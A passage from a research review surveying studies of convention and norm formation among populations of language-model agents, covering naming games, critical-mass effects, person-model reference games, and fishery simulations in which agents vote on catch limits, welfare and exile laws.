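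A tendency to defer to public opinion could help a model learn local rules about possession, but it could also lead the model to accept a taking that the former owner still disputes. The disputes differed in several details, so the comparisons cannot show that recognition or material value caused the changes on its own. The respondents all came from one country. The researchers asked only for judgments and did not test whether a model that assigns the cottage to the heir would also keep out of it.

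### Agreeing on a name

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) studied whether models can settle on a new convention. They used the naming game, in which two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list. Both gain points if the names match and lose points otherwise. In the main experiments, 24 copies of a model chose from ten letters of the alphabet, each with a memory of its last five meetings. The prompt did not mention that the agents belonged to a larger group.

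Populations of all four models tested agreed on a single name. All did so by round 15 except those built on Llama 2, the least advanced of the four, which took longer. Populations also reached agreement with 200 agents, and when the list of names included all 26 letters.

Any letter would have worked equally well, so agreeing on one meets the loose definition of a convention. But populations settled on some letters much more often than others. With the whole alphabet available, they consistently settled on A, because individual agents strongly preferred it from the start.

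A group could favour one name even when its members started with no preference. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with the letters M and Q. Agents chose them about equally often in their first two meetings. They almost always repeated their choice after a successful first meeting and switched after a failed one. In the third meeting, agents that had failed with M and then with Q returned to M 85% of the time, while agents that had failed with Q and then with M returned to Q only 45% of the time. Small differences like this made M more common, so agents succeeded with it more often and used it more.

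The models treated M and Q differently, even though the game's rules treat them identically. Other-play trains agents to ignore such differences between labels, but a language model has associations with every label it reads. A population of models might similarly favour "owner" over "intruder" because of the words alone, whatever the payoffs.

### The first name on the list

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran a similar naming game with twelve models small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Ten formed conventions, six of them after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the benchmark could detect one. Full records survive for five of those six, and in all five, each of the first twenty meetings ended in a match on the first name in the list. Random choices would have matched about one time in ten.

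This apparent agreement without negotiation could have come from the setup, because every agent had seen the names in the same order and the program had counted unreadable replies as votes for the first name. Bin Tareaf then gave each agent its own shuffled list and replaced unreadable replies with random names. The five models still settled on the same letter as before, but they needed 75 to 129 meetings. A sixth model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached agreement in only two of three runs and took at least 14 times as long as before.

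The original speed therefore came partly from list order and partly from a shared preference for one letter. Some negotiation remained, but even with shuffled lists the models agreed much faster than the classical mathematical model of the naming game, which takes a median of 2,076 meetings. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start, so list order cannot explain their results.

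Shared preferences also make repeating a simulation a less informative test of whether a different rule could emerge. Copies of one language model have all learned from the same text, so every run starts with the same learned preferences. If every population decided that holders keep what they have, the rule might have come from the training text rather than from anything in the simulated world.

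A stronger test changes the payoffs so that the familiar behaviour is no longer the best choice. Bin Tareaf did this with the ultimatum game, in which one player offers the other part of 100 points. Normally, if the other player refuses, neither gets anything. In the altered version, refusing earned 40 points, so a player should reject any offer below 40. Only one of the twelve models set its threshold at 40. Another, Qwen3-32B, rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which is close to how people behave in the normal game. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, even 10 points when it could have had 40.

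Researchers could test possession in the same way by rewarding agents for giving way to newcomers. This would show whether a model keeps to the human habit of deferring to holders or adapts to the game's rewards. Bin Tareaf's models were far weaker than the strongest available in 2026, so larger ones might adapt much better.

### Overturning a convention

Once a population had agreed on a name, Ashery and colleagues added a minority of committed agents that always used a different one. If the minority was large enough, the other agents switched to its name. Replacing a name that the model favoured took more committed agents than replacing one it did not.

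The size of the minority needed, called the critical mass, varied widely between models. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) report in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* that it ranged from 2% to 67% in these populations, compared with 25% in experiments with people. Bin Tareaf could estimate it for seven models, and none fell within the human range of 21–25%. Two switched at 20% and five needed at least 30%.

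The critical mass also depends on who the committed agents talk to. Passaro and colleagues simulated up to 100,000 agents on networks, using an earlier study's records of how four models choose between two words after each possible history. In the network with the most unequally distributed connections, the median critical mass was 16% when the researchers placed committed agents at random, 35% when they placed them in the least connected positions, and 3% when they placed them in the most connected ones.

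Some networks of agents may never reach a single convention. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, connected 16 agents in eight network layouts, giving each agent three neighbours. Centralised or clustered networks kept more competing names than decentralised ones. When agents could remember more of their past meetings, the centralised networks settled sooner, but into separate groups with different names. The agents mostly chose the name they expected their partner to use, based on recent meetings, rather than the name that had earned them the most.

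Neighbouring groups of language models might therefore form different rules about possession if they had to form one. But agents in the naming game have no conflict of interest, because both gain equally from any matching name. A possession rule always gives a disputed patch to one agent, and the other may have reason to challenge it.

### When a person and a model have to agree

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026) compares how people and models develop shared descriptions. In each game, two partners saw the same ten figures made of simple geometric shapes. One described a figure and the other tried to pick it out, and then they swapped roles. Over 50 rounds, each figure came up five times. People usually begin such games with long descriptions and end with short nicknames that both partners understand.

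The researchers kept data from 109 participants in the first experiment. Some played with another person and some with GPT-5, and the instructions referred to both only as "partner". GPT-5 also played with copies of itself. The table compares the first block of ten rounds with later ones. Word overlap is the number of words shared by two descriptions of the same figure, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined.

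| Pair | Correct choices | Words per description | Word overlap with the previous block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 81%, rising to 93% | 20, falling to 6 | 0.23, rising to 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56%, rising to 99% | 58, falling to 56 | Highest throughout, and about twice the human level by the end |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54%, rising to about 70% | About 30 by the end | 0.23, rising to 0.30 |

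Pairs of people and pairs of models each developed reliable descriptions of the figures, but in very different styles. People mostly compared the figures to something familiar, such as an ice skater. GPT-5 described triangles and angles at length, and had no reason to be brief because writing takes it no effort. In mixed pairs, people often proposed a nickname that the model did not adopt. When paired with another copy of itself, GPT-5 was more likely to reuse its wording after a success, but it showed no clear sign of doing so with people.

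Jones and colleagues then tried to fix this with a prompt that told GPT-5 to use comparisons, keep its descriptions short and shorten them as the game went on. In a second experiment with 142 participants, the model's messages became about as short as people's, and mixed pairs made more correct choices than with the original prompt. Mixed pairs still did significantly worse than pairs of people, and reused each other's words less. Yet 59% of those who played with this version thought their partner was human, compared with 12% for the original.

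Copies of GPT-5 with the new prompt developed short, accurate descriptions with each other, so brevity alone did not explain the problem with people. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners must interpret the figures similarly before they can build a convention. For example, a person and a model may think "leaping dancer" describes different figures.

The result resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. Two copies of GPT-5 share their training and their prompt, so their success does not show that models from different companies would succeed together. The researchers did not pair GPT-5 with another model. Doing so would help show whether the gap is between people and machines or just between partners with different histories.

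A person and a model might both accept that holders keep what they have but disagree about who counts as the holder. The COAT disputes suggest this could happen, although nobody in that study had to reach agreement with anyone else.

### Sharing a fishery

Researchers have also given language models a common resource to manage. Many start from GovSim, a simulation that Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024, in which agents share a fishery, talk between harvests and lose the fish if they catch too many. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes GovSim's agents as cooperating better when the prompt stated what would happen if everyone fished above a certain amount.

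Gupta and colleagues built a simulated fishery in which agents get no such explanation and have to work out the effects of their actions. Each round, an agent chooses how hard to fish and can punish another agent, though punishment reduces the wealth of both. It then sees how some of the others fared. The agents also propose norms in ordinary language and vote on one for the whole group.

If S fish remain after a harvest and the lake can hold K, then rS(1 − S/K) new fish appear. The researchers set r to 0.2 in a harsh environment and 0.6 in a rich one, so 50 fish left in a lake that holds 100 would produce 5 new fish in the harsh environment and 15 in the rich one. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when the first agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

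In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than any other model, often for all 50 rounds, and adjusted its norms as conditions changed. Groups built on Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o usually lasted about 30 rounds, whether they started with altruistic or selfish beliefs. Some agents with altruistic beliefs starved because they caught too little.

The researchers removed parts of the design in tests with three models to see which parts helped. Groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average when agents had neither a voted norm nor information about others' success, 17.6 with only the information, and 27.1 with only the voted norm. The information may have helped little because agents could copy whoever had just caught the most. The voted norm gave everyone the same limit to aim for.

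These norms concern how much each agent may take from a lake that nobody owns. Agents built up their own wealth but could not take each other's, so the experiment did not test whether they would respect another agent's wealth.

### Laws that agents write and reject

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) extended GovSim so that agents could make binding laws, including laws about each other's savings. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs 7 fish per round. The fish remaining after each harvest double in number, up to the lake's capacity. An agent that catches too few fish draws on its savings, and drops out permanently if they can't cover the shortfall.

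The agents write their laws as short computer programs. A checker tests each one and lists its immediate effects before the agents vote. A law that passes runs automatically in every later round. It can limit catches, move savings between agents and a common treasury, or exclude an agent from the fishery, but it cannot create fish.

Rehm tested eight models in three environments. In the rich environment, the lake has a capacity of 100 fish and can supply 50 per round when full, more than the 35 that five agents need. In the other two, capacity falls to 65 or 56, so the lake can eventually supply only 32.5 or 28 per round. In the rich environment, 75.0% of groups with laws and 52.5% of groups without them completed all 12 rounds without anyone starving, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. When fish were scarce, laws made no clear difference.

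Agents proposed 2,171 valid laws in the main experiment and enacted 531 of them, about a quarter.

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share of these that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limits | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, with the excluded agent named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile that might take effect later | 4.5% | 7.1% |
| Other | 2.5% | 18.5% |

In the harshest environment, the lake could feed four agents but not five. Some exile laws might have saved most of the group, but the agents almost always voted them down. Agents who proposed a law typically wrote a general rule, such as removing the newest members, and learned whom it would exclude only from the checker's report. Without extended reasoning, agents in this environment voted for their own proposal 66% of the time if it would exclude only others, and 19% if it would exclude them.

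Exile was much less of a problem when the treasury started with 100 fish. In the harshest environment, 11 of 40 groups then survived without starvation, compared with 1 of 40 when the treasury started empty. Ten of those 11 groups kept all five members because the agents passed laws to share out the reserve.

### Moral concern and votes

Rehm also asked models to vote on a fixed exile law while varying a short note in the prompt. With no note, models in the harshest environment accepted their own exile on 34% of ballots. A note about duty to the community raised this to 91%, and a note about self-interest lowered it to 2.5%. The models reported an ethical concern on more than 90% of ballots under every version of the prompt, so reporting a concern did not predict how they voted.

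Procedure influenced the models more than harm did. Their support for removing another agent fell by 28 percentage points when they were told that exile required a documented offence and a prior warning, but by only 10 points when they were told that the excluded agent would not survive. The models seem to have treated membership partly as something an agent could lose only through a fair process, which is closer to a legal right than to mere possession.

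In a further test, an exile law won 8.3% of votes when the ballot named the agent it would remove immediately, and 54.7% when the removal would happen only in a future crisis. Two-thirds of the reasons voters gave for their votes on the delayed law mentioned the removal, so overlooking it does not fully explain the difference. The COAT judgments need similar caution, because a model may say that a cottage belongs to the heir and still approve a rule that would eventually take it away.

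### What the agents did with each other's fish

The agents in Rehm's fishery made laws about each other's property, including progressive taxes and payments to members who were short of fish. A majority could impose such laws on a member who objected. One group passed a law that topped up poor members' savings but did not deduct the fish from the treasury, so the checker would have cancelled the payments whenever they came due.

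However, the program prevented an agent acting alone from taking another's savings, much as Fruit Market's built-in exchange protected its traders. The votes therefore show how models tax, support and exclude each other under rules they make together, but not whether a model would leave another agent's catch alone if it could take it.
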